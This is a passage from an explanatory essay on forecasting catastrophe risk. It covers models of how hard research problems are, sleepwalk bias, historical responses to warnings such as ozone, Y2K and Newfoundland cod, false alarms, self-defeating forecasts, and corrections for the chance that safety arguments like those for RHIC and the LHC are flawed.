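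These records are useful for correcting an engineer's schedule, such as the five years allowed earlier for building and flying a spacecraft. They provide little evidence about how long it takes to find a method, because people usually schedule a project only after deciding that it can be done.

### How far the choice of class moves the answer

Suppose someone asks how likely researchers are to solve a new problem within ten years. Each record gives a different answer:

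| Reference class | Chance within ten years | What the class leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures, at AI Impacts' half-life | 6% | Many that mathematicians solved quickly |
| Conjectures, at Hisano and Sornette's rate | 10% | Many that mathematicians solved quickly |
| Megaprojects with a ten-year schedule | 10% | Problems with no known method |
| Mao and colleagues' eight older vaccines | 38% | Vaccines that nobody has got to work |
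| Their ten COVID-19 vaccines | 100% | Failed candidates and decades of earlier research |

An analyst has to choose a row by judging how similar the new problem is to the ones in each class, and more data would not settle that choice. The most useful question is probably whether anyone has solved a closely related problem. For example, the fast end of the table would be a reasonable choice for a vaccine against another coronavirus, but not for one against a virus unlike any that vaccines have worked against.

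AI Impacts collected its conjectures to help forecast progress on open theoretical problems in AI. Bergal says the data are informative to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones. If they do, a given problem would have about a 14% chance of being solved within 25 years. But nobody has shown how closely the two kinds of problem resemble each other, and the 14% should carry little weight until someone does.

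### An even chance for each tenfold increase

Cotton-Barratt proposes a different starting point for problems with no good reference class. He assumes that solving a problem takes a fixed amount of effort and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. The analyst chooses the smallest and largest plausible amounts and assigns equal probability to each tenfold increase between them.

The analyst uses tenfold steps because the scale of the problem is unknown. Spreading the probability evenly over a range of 1 to 10,000 researcher-years would put 90% of it above 1,000, which is a confident claim that the problem is very hard.

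If x is the smallest plausible effort and y is the largest, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

P(success by z) = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose a problem would take between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve, with a 25% chance that the work required falls within each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Researchers have spent 100 researcher-years without success, which rules out the steps from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100. The other two steps, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, are still equally likely, so each now has a 50% chance. Continuing to a total of 1,000 researcher-years therefore has a 50% chance of success.

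The 100 researcher-years already spent were 1% of the maximum, but there was originally a 50% chance that they would be enough to solve the problem. The remaining probability is split equally between the next 900 researcher-years, which would bring the total to 1,000, and the 9,000 after that, which would bring it to 10,000.

The upper limit strongly affects the estimate and is usually a guess. If the problem could take up to a million researcher-years, four tenfold steps would remain after the first 100, and the chance of success by 1,000 would be 25% instead of 50%. The lower limit stops affecting the estimate once the work done exceeds it.

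### When there may be no solution

The calculation so far assumes that a solution exists. When a reader pointed this out, Cotton-Barratt agreed that he should have mentioned it and said that the simple version of his model could fairly easily allow for the possibility that the problem has no solution.

Suppose there was a 20% chance at the start that no solution exists. The remaining 80% is divided equally among the four tenfold steps, so each has 20%. If the first 100 researcher-years fail, the first two steps are ruled out, along with their 40% of the probability. Three possibilities remain: the problem takes 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, it takes 1,000 to 10,000, or it has no solution. Each started at 20%, so each now has a probability of one third.

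| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance of success by ten times that effort, if a solution certainly exists | The same, with a 20% chance at the start that none exists | Chance that none exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The failed work has lowered the chance that a solution exists from 80% to 67%. Multiplying 67% by the 50% chance of success from the simpler model gives a 33% chance of success. Using the original 80% would give 40%, which is too high.

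An insoluble problem would need infinite time, so earlier warning in this example could never reduce the chance of being late below one third. It might still give people time to find a different kind of response.

### What the model assumes about effort

Cotton-Barratt names two cases in which the even spread is wrong. In the first, the problem includes a long, predictable task as well as the unknown part, such as clinical trials for a vaccine, so a very quick solution is impossible. In the second, people already have a slow method that is sure to work, so the difficulty cannot be much greater than the effort that method requires.

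His update after a failure also depends on people recognising success. Mathematicians can check a proof, and a trial can show whether a vaccine protects people. Another of his examples is writing down a concrete description of human values, and it is much less clear how anyone would check an answer to that. Researchers might reject a good answer, or stop work because they had accepted a bad one.

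How strongly failure suggests that a problem is hard also depends on how researchers divided their effort. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who thinks of several approaches without knowing which are good, and who can succeed only by working on a good one. If researchers spent all 100 researcher-years on one approach, their failure might mean only that they chose badly. Failure after spreading the same effort over ten very different approaches would be stronger evidence that the problem is hard.

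Forecasters also have to convert researcher-years into calendar years to compare them with a warning time. Ninety people could supply the next 900 researcher-years in ten years, and 900 people could supply them in one if they could all work at the same time, but often they can't. Suppose the work includes five experiments that take two years each, and researchers need the result of each one to design the next. Then the work takes at least ten years, and hiring 900 people instead of 90 saves no time.

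Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this "serial depth". He compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to complete the structure of one storey before starting the next. Serial depth is a reason to begin research early, but he is less sure about it than about any other effect he discusses. The examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead. The five experiments above are invented, and an analyst would need some evidence that the actual problem involves a long sequence of steps before assuming that it does.

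### Work that has to wait

Ord also gives a reason to delay specific research. People see distant threats poorly, so early researchers may work on the wrong danger, or on the wrong part of the right one. He thinks it quite plausible that such research is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later. General preparation, such as training people, raising money or working out which risks matter most, is better done early because it remains useful when the details change.

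Researchers had developed mRNA vaccine technology before COVID-19 appeared, without knowing which virus would come next, but nobody could design the vaccine until scientists sequenced the virus in January 2020. The earlier work allowed Moderna to give the first volunteer in its trial a dose on 16 March, about nine weeks after the sequence came out. When work has to wait for the hazard to appear, the analyst should count its duration from that point, however many years people have spent preparing.

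Ord's main example was AI. A survey available in 2014 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he took this to mean that most of the risk was at least 25 years away. Nearly half of that time has now passed, so the reason to wait is weaker than when he wrote.

At the end of the essay, Ord added an argument from Cotton-Barratt for doing more specific research early, which Cotton-Barratt (2015) develops in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. People don't know when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. If the risk comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of research will have made more difference.

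The even-per-tenfold model can quantify this disagreement. Suppose a problem certainly has a solution, which takes between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years to find. There is a 20% chance that the hazard arrives early, after only 100 researcher-years of work, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, after 1,000. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success if the total is 100, and about 0.011 if it is 1,000. Work done now helps in both cases, but later work helps only if the hazard arrives late. On average, a researcher-year now adds 0.030 percentage points and a later one adds 0.009, so working now is 3.5 times as valuable.

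Ord's factor of ten could reverse this. If research done now is only a tenth as useful whenever the hazard arrives, later work is nearly three times as valuable. But if the hazard arrives early, research done now may have been well aimed, because its target was not distant. If the factor of ten applies only when the hazard is late, working now is still 2.6 times as valuable as working later. The choice then depends on whether today's researchers would be studying the right thing if the hazard came soon. That is more likely if the hazard would come from a technology that already exists.

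## Predicting how hard people will try

How soon people solve a problem depends partly on how many work on it, and a warning can change that number within months. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters tend to overlook this. They assume people will walk into a disaster as if asleep, although people who see one coming often work hard to prevent it. He calls this error sleepwalk bias.

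For the invented asteroid, a forecaster with sleepwalk bias would give the business-as-usual 20% instead of the all-things-considered 10%. Schubert's own examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, forecasts that the world would run short of resources, and the Year 2000 computer bug.

### Predictions and warnings

Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. The other is that people confuse a prediction, which is what the forecaster would bet on, with a warning about what will happen unless we act.

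Global Policy Journal's *What is the Harm in Forecasting Catastrophe due to Man-Made Global Warming?* quotes both warnings and predictions about the climate. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, warned in 2008, "We're toast if we don't get on to a very different path." His statement could still be correct if the world changes path and avoids the disaster. The microbiologist Frank Fenner predicted in 2010 that humanity would become extinct and said it was already too late to do anything. Human survival would refute his prediction. Scoring warnings as if they were predictions will make them seem too pessimistic.

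Schubert thinks some people may blur the difference between predicting disaster and warning what will happen if nobody acts, because this motivates action. People know that somebody will do something about a serious danger, so a warning about what happens if nobody acts may not worry them much. A flat prediction of disaster may prompt more work to prevent it, which then makes the prediction false.

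He cautions that sleepwalk bias is only one reason to think forecasts are too gloomy, and that there might be stronger reasons to think they are too optimistic. People who study existential risk may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. Optimism can also be self-defeating, because people who expect others to deal with a danger may do less about it.

Commenters on the essay offered counterexamples. The First World War followed more than a month in which diplomats failed to resolve the crisis. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left with empty seats. Schubert replied that he had never claimed people always act in time. He also asked whether anyone had wrongly predicted that these disasters would be prevented, since only such predictions would show a bias in the opposite direction.

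His own examples need to meet an equally strict standard. A failed prediction of disaster supports him only if the threat was real and people averted it by trying harder than the forecaster expected. One commenter cited the cartoonist Scott Adams, who listed global nuclear war among the slow-moving disasters that humanity saw coming and avoided. Another objected that the Soviet Union had collapsed to everyone's surprise, which is different from people finding a way to avoid a war. A third pointed out that both sides were picking examples, and that a fair test would need a representative sample of warnings.

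### Four warnings and what followed

Four well-documented cases cannot provide that sample, but they show how much the response can vary.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC use and later to end nearly all of it. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Slides by CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cite a UN estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Someone who predicted in 1974 that the world would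 act would have been right, but the agreement took thirteen years.

**The Year 2000 fault.** Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, and a widely read article in *Computerworld* warned of it in 1993. Most of the repair work was done in the last few years before the deadline, at an estimated cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Little went wrong on the day, but some faults were missed. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People still dispute how much damage the fault would have done without the repairs.

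**Newfoundland cod.** Canada took control of the cod off its east coast in 1977 and set a yearly catch limit. In December 1986 a report for inshore fishermen argued that the government's estimates of the stock were more than double what they should have been, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. In January 1989 the government's own scientists said the limit would have to fall from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for the Canadian Parliament. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses", which was less than a quarter of the cut the scientists had asked for.

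In March 1990 an independent panel called for an immediate reduction in fishing. The minister accepted its general principles but refused a further cut that year because of the hardship it would cause. From 1989 to 1991 fleets caught about 620,000 tonnes, nearly 250,000 more than a limit of 125,000 a year would have allowed. By 1992 the spawning stock had fallen from about 400,000 tonnes to 110,000 at most, and in July the government closed the fishery. About 30,000 people lost their work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. The closure was supposed to last two years but lasted until 2024.

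The threat was real, though a smaller catch might not have averted it. Emery also lists unusually cold water, seals and foreign fishing among the possible causes, and an international group of scientists could not settle the matter in June 1992.

**COVID-19.** Officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and Taiwan began checking passengers from the city the same day. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, with 98 known cases outside China. Most governments in Europe and the Americas did not restrict daily life until March, and by 11 March there were about 37,000 known cases outside China. The effort then became enormous, with billions of people under restrictions by April and a vaccine in less than a year. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million more deaths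 than normal in 2020 and 2021. Someone who judged the response from February alone would have badly underestimated what people would do by the end of the year, though much of that effort came too late to contain the disease.

### What predicts a response

A timely response seems more likely when people can see early damage, there is a cheap substitute for whatever causes the danger, few actors have to coordinate, and the warning leaves enough time to act.

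| | Ozone | Year 2000 fault | Cod | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible early damage | Antarctic hole in 1985 | Programs that failed when given later dates | Unclear, because total catches held up | Full hospitals in Wuhan, then in Italy |
| Cheap substitute | Yes, for most uses of CFCs | Repaired software, costly in total | None for the lost jobs | None before vaccines |
| Few actors | A small number of CFC makers | Many, but most could repair their own systems | One government for nearly all the stock | Nearly every government and household |
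| Time after a clear warning | Decades | About six years | About three years | Weeks |

The cod case shows that few actors and several years of warning are not enough. Canada managed the whole stock, and on average only 3% to 5% of the fish were outside its waters. But the fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, most of them in places with little other work. A minister who cut the catch would cause certain losses at once to prevent uncertain ones later. *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019), from the conservation group Oceans North, likewise blames short-term economic concerns rather than a shortage of laws or evidence.

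The early signs were also less clear than they look now. The inshore catch fell by 36% between 1982 and 1986, but by 1990 it had returned to its 1982 level. Fleets with better equipment can keep landing plenty of fish while the stock shrinks, so the catch was a poor measure of the danger.

Schubert later added his own conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. They include a catastrophe that arrives too fast, one that is hard to observe or does not seem urgent to voters, conflicts between the people who would have to cooperate, and a problem that turns out to be technically harder than expected. He suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't. If so, cutting every pessimistic forecast by the same amount would be a mistake.

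Four cases cannot show how much each condition matters, especially as it is easy to find explanations once the outcomes are known.

### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, made a more systematic attempt to learn from old warnings. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) collected case studies of hazards such as asbestos, CFCs and overfishing. According to the closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. They also told authors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time (edie, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*).

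A recurring finding was that people had credible warnings long before they acted. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface's conclusion that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

But the editors chose cases in which the warning had proved right. Cambridge Network, a business network, describes the first volume as a set of concerns that people took too lightly and that later turned out to justify action. Such a collection can't show how often people respond in time. Suppose people avert 80 of 100 real threats. A study that starts from the damage will examine only the other 20, and find a failure every time. Schubert's list has the opposite problem, because a search for predictions of disaster that didn't come true will miss all 20.

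A collection of correct warnings also cannot show how many warnings are wrong. AIER, a free-market think tank, complains in an article that writers celebrate the few people who foresaw a disaster and forget the many whose predictions of doom were wrong. The agency's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but found none they considered suitable. According to edie, they named the Year 2000 fault as a case for future study. They therefore listed it as a possible false alarm, whereas Schubert lists it as a disaster that people averted.

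The second volume, from 2013, tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for cases that critics had called needless regulation and found 88. They accepted only four:

- The US government's decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- Warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- Restrictions on the use of radiation to preserve food.
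- A decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force.

In about a third of the 88 cases, they concluded the risk was real. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a federal research programme found that it had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

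The four false alarms among the 88 cases (4.5%) don't give the rate at which warnings turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. That test is hard to pass, since proving that something is harmless can take decades. Leaving out the unsettled cases gives about 29 real risks and four false alarms, so 12% were false. That is still low for a list drawn up largely by critics of regulation. But the count excludes false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation, such as the autism scare, which reduced vaccination in Britain.

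Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their study can't support that comparison, because they did not search for ignored warnings in the same way.

A decision to act on an alarm may have been sensible even if the alarm proved false. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and every earlier new strain known to the experts had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme would have been worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4%.

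The virus never returned. The government had vaccinated 40 million people when it suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, which affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but some officials thought distributing it would then take too long. Storage would have avoided the side effects but left less time to respond, so the choice depended on how fast the flu would spread.

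### Why success looks like a false alarm

A successful precaution, such as deflecting an asteroid, can look like a waste of money because no disaster follows. This is often called the preparedness paradox.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threat is real. A real threat has a 90% chance of causing a disaster if people ignore it and a 10% chance if they work hard to prevent it. If people ignore the threat and nothing happens, the chance that it was real falls to 9% (5% ÷ 55%). If they work hard and nothing happens, it falls only to 47% (45% ÷ 95%). The absence of a disaster is therefore strong evidence of a false alarm if people ignored the threat, but almost none if they worked hard to prevent it.

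Better evidence comes from countries that made less effort. Italy and South Korea spent relatively little on the Year 2000 fault and had few serious problems, which suggests that other countries spent more than they needed to. The comparison is imperfect, because countries that did little still benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had repaired. Scientists could assess the threat to ozone without such a comparison, by measuring the chlorine from CFCs in the upper atmosphere and showing how it destroyed ozone.

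The paradox also affects the record that future forecasters will use. If analysts count averted disasters as false alarms, they will underestimate both how dangerous the hazards were and how well people responded. These errors partly cancel when analysts estimate the overall risk, but not when governments or other funders decide whether to keep paying for the response.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

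A forecast of disaster can lead people to act, so the forecaster has to allow for that effect. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic as an everyday example, since drivers who hear that a road will be busy may choose another one.

Suppose that the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody announces a forecast, and that each percentage point in the announced risk prompts enough work to lower the real risk by half a point:

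realised risk = 0.4 − 0.5 × announced risk

| Announced risk | Realised risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

When a forecast affects how hard people try, it is accurate only if it equals the risk that remains after they respond to it. If a forecaster announces the original 40%, the risk will fall to 20%. If the forecaster announces 20% instead, people will do less than if they had heard 40%, and the risk will be 30%. The accurate forecast a, which mathematicians call a fixed point, satisfies a = 0.4 − 0.5a, so 1.5a = 0.4 and a is about 0.27.

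*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used fixed points to answer Morgenstern. It studied price forecasts and showed that a correct public forecast exists if the quantity being forecast has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast, so a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls the same year.

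For a single probability, the realised risk cannot be below an announcement of 0% or above an announcement of 100%. Some announcement from 0% to 100% must therefore equal the risk that results from it, unless the realised risk jumps as the announcement changes.

Real responses sometimes jump. Suppose a risk is 40% unless the government launches a programme that cuts it to 10%, and the government does so only if the announced risk is 30% or more. Announcing a risk below 30% then leads to a risk of 40%, and announcing 30% or more leads to a risk of 10%, so no announcement matches the resulting risk. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also found, in a more general model of markets, that a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

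In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that, despite the jumps, a forecaster who can choose announcements partly at random and learn from many cases can make forecasts that match outcomes on average. In the example of the government with a threshold, the forecaster could announce 29.9% two thirds of the time and 30% one third of the time. The average outcome would be 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10% = 30%, almost exactly the average forecast. This might suit a hospital that makes thousands of forecasts, but for a single catastrophe it would mean letting chance decide whether the government acts.

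Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, this requires knowing how much people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If people in the example responded half as strongly, the realised risk would be 0.4 − 0.25a and the correct announcement would be 32% instead of 27%.

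Trial and error can help if people respond only mildly to the forecast. With the original formula, announcing 40%, then 20%, then 30%, then 25% gets closer to 27% each time. But if each announced point lowered the risk by 1.5 points, the correct figure would be 16%, and a forecaster who started at 20% would go to 10%, then 25%, then 2.5%, moving further from 16% each time.

Forecasts can also make themselves true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. If trackers hear that a bank will collapse, they withdraw their money and may cause the collapse. Hermits may stop preparing for a disaster when they hear that everyone else is working on it, so an optimistic forecast can defeat itself.

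The most accurate forecast is also not always the safest. In the table, the accurate announcement leaves a 27% chance of disaster, while a false announcement of 80% removes the danger. Perdomo argues more generally that a forecast can match what happens and still be undesirable. An official might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but people who discover the exaggeration will probably respond less to the next warning, which may be about a larger danger.

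### One forecast for each level of effort

Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing conditional forecasts, as the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends. Instead of announcing one overall risk, they state the risk at each level of effort:

| What governments do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Keep spending at today's level | 40% |
| Double spending within a year | 25% |
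| Double spending and build a backup | 10% |

These invented figures do not have to allow for how the public reacts to the forecast. If the forecast frightens governments into doubling their spending, the 25% figure applies, and 40% is still a correct estimate of the risk without that increase. The announcement changes which row applies but not the number in it, as long as it affects the risk only through the listed actions.

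The overall risk still depends on how governments react to the forecast. If they ignore it, the chances of the three levels of effort might be 70%, 20% and 10%, and the overall risk would be 34%. If they take it seriously, the chances might be 20%, 50% and 30%, and the overall risk would be 23.5%. A forecaster who also publishes an all-things-considered estimate, as Ord did, has to predict that reaction, but readers can substitute their own prediction.

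Conditional forecasts also show what extra effort would achieve. Here, doubling spending cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, and the backup cuts it by another 15. The essay suggests that some of the disagreement over the risks of advanced AI may come from people assuming different levels of effort without saying so. Publishing a risk estimate for each level would show how much disagreement remains when people assume the same effort.

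The levels of effort have to be specific enough for someone to check which one happened. "Governments take the threat seriously" is too vague, because people could argue afterwards about whether they had. Forecasters also shouldn't copy disaster rates from past cases straight into the table. Governments usually try hardest against the worst dangers, so disasters may have been more common where effort was high, just as death rates are higher among people in intensive care. A forecaster who used those past rates would conclude that effort makes disasters more likely. Each row should instead give the chance of disaster if governments made that level of effort against the same danger.

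## When the estimate itself may be wrong

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster bases that number on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. This matters most when the number is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask in *Probing the Improbable* what a reader should believe when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion.

### A report of one in a billion

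Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The figure in the report is P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, because its authors cannot allow for mistakes they haven't noticed. The argument is either sound or flawed, so a reader can find the overall chance by adding the two cases:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and his co-authors suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also suppose that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then

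P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report. Even if the reported figure were zero, the second term would be the same.

The method of adjusting a reported probability for possible error could itself be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that reports deserve to be taken at face value should still take a weighted average of the reported and adjusted figures. If the reported figure is one in a billion and the adjusted figure is one in a million, the average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

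### How often arguments fail

Nobody has counted the mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at errors elsewhere. Cokol and colleagues (2007) found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

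Hospital staff also make mistakes in simple arithmetic when lives depend on the answer. Studies of drug charts found errors in a median of about 5% of cases. Between 15% and 40% of those errors were in the dose, so staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and his co-authors doubt they are many orders of magnitude better, and consider 1 mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess.

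An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations:

| Part | For an asteroid's orbit | A past failure |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The law of gravity | Lord Kelvin put Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet |
| Model | The asteroid's position and speed, and which other bodies to include | The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had ignored reactions in one form of lithium |
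| Calculation | Projecting the orbit forward | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones |

The theory and the model only have to be accurate enough for the question. Newton's law of gravity is not exactly right, but it is good enough for most orbits. If the calculations are as likely to be correct whatever the theory and model, then

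P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

With invented values of 99.9%, 98% and 99%, P(A) is about 97%. That leaves about a 3% chance of a flaw somewhere, most likely in the model.

Catastrophe estimates have also differed so much that some must have been badly wrong. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on altered flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus and safety measures then fail to contain it, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

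### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started in New York State, some people feared that it could produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Dar and colleagues (1999) put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned that high-energy particles from space have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and that stars would explode more often if those collisions made dangerous strangelets.

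Their argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the risk they reported.

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a flaw in its safety case, which relied partly on Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this using a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

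The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a similar worry about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. The next year a prominent physicist questioned whether Hawking radiation happens.

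A paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008) then gave three arguments, each of which would still protect Earth if the ones before it failed:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they don't decay, they probably keep their electric charge. Particles from space would have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside Earth and destroyed it long ago.
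3. If they are both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer to consume Earth than the planet will last anyway, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Supporting an estimate with several separate arguments can greatly reduce the chance that it rests entirely on mistakes. Suppose that each of three arguments has a 5% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three arguments fail is 0.0125%. But arguments can have common-cause failures too. A 1% chance of one mistake that ruins all three would raise the chance to at least 1%, 80 times higher.

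Giddings and Mangano's arguments rely on different physics from one another, so they are less likely to share a mistake. The people who checked them were less independent. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its Theory Division, and that one of them was Mangano. Another CERN theorist, John Ellis, said in 2010 that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion". This doesn't show that the physics was wrong, but assessors who expect to find a machine safe may look less hard for mistakes.

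The LHC has since run for years without harming Earth, which was the expected outcome whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in a billion.

### Correcting the odds that a response fails

The same formula applies to safeguards. Suppose that engineers claim a 0.1% chance that an asteroid deflection will fail. There is a 5% chance that their analysis is flawed, and in that case the deflection has a 30% chance of failing (all invented figures). The chance of failure is

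0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 1.6%

The corrected failure risk of 1.6% is 16 times what the engineers claimed. The correction also changes which improvements are worth paying for. By the same analysis, making the spacecraft ten times as reliable would lower the risk only to 1.5%, while an independent review that halved the chance of a hidden flaw would lower it to 0.85%.

With the 5% and the 30% held fixed, other claims change as follows:

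| Claimed chance of failure | Corrected chance |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 96.4% |

The correction moves every claim towards 30%. It raises very low claims, hardly affects moderate ones and lowers claims of near-certain doom. The change in the last row is small in percentage points, but it raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 28. The correction would be much larger for a weaker argument for doom. If the argument had a 50% chance of being flawed, and the chance of failure in that case were 10%, the 99.9% would fall to 55%.

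### The hardest number to find

The formula's result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest part to estimate. A sensible starting point is what the reader would have believed without the argument. If astronomers wrongly calculate that an asteroid will miss, the reader can fall back on how rarely asteroids of that size hit Earth. For a deflection mission, the reader could use the failure rate of other spacecraft on their first attempt at something new. There is no obvious fallback for a new kind of collider.

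"Flawed" also has to mean the same thing in both parts of the calculation. For instance, overlooking the shared cause in the earlier three-barrier example would turn a 1.1% chance of failure into a reported 0.1%. If that were the only kind of flaw, the corrected chance in the deflection example would be 0.15% instead of 1.6%. Retractions and dosing errors include many mistakes that would barely change a conclusion, so combining their rates with a 30% chance of disaster would exaggerate the risk. A flaw may also leave the conclusion intact, as with RHIC, where the repaired argument still gave a tiny risk.

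Ord and his co-authors try to avoid guessing P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, by asking how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and call for more work on it.

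But the probability is arguably well below 0.15%. A disaster would require the LHC to make black holes that last and grow quickly, and a mistake in the safety paper would not make it any more likely that the LHC can make black holes. This reasoning could also be wrong, so it needs its own allowance for error, but it shows that 0.15% is a fairly loose upper limit.

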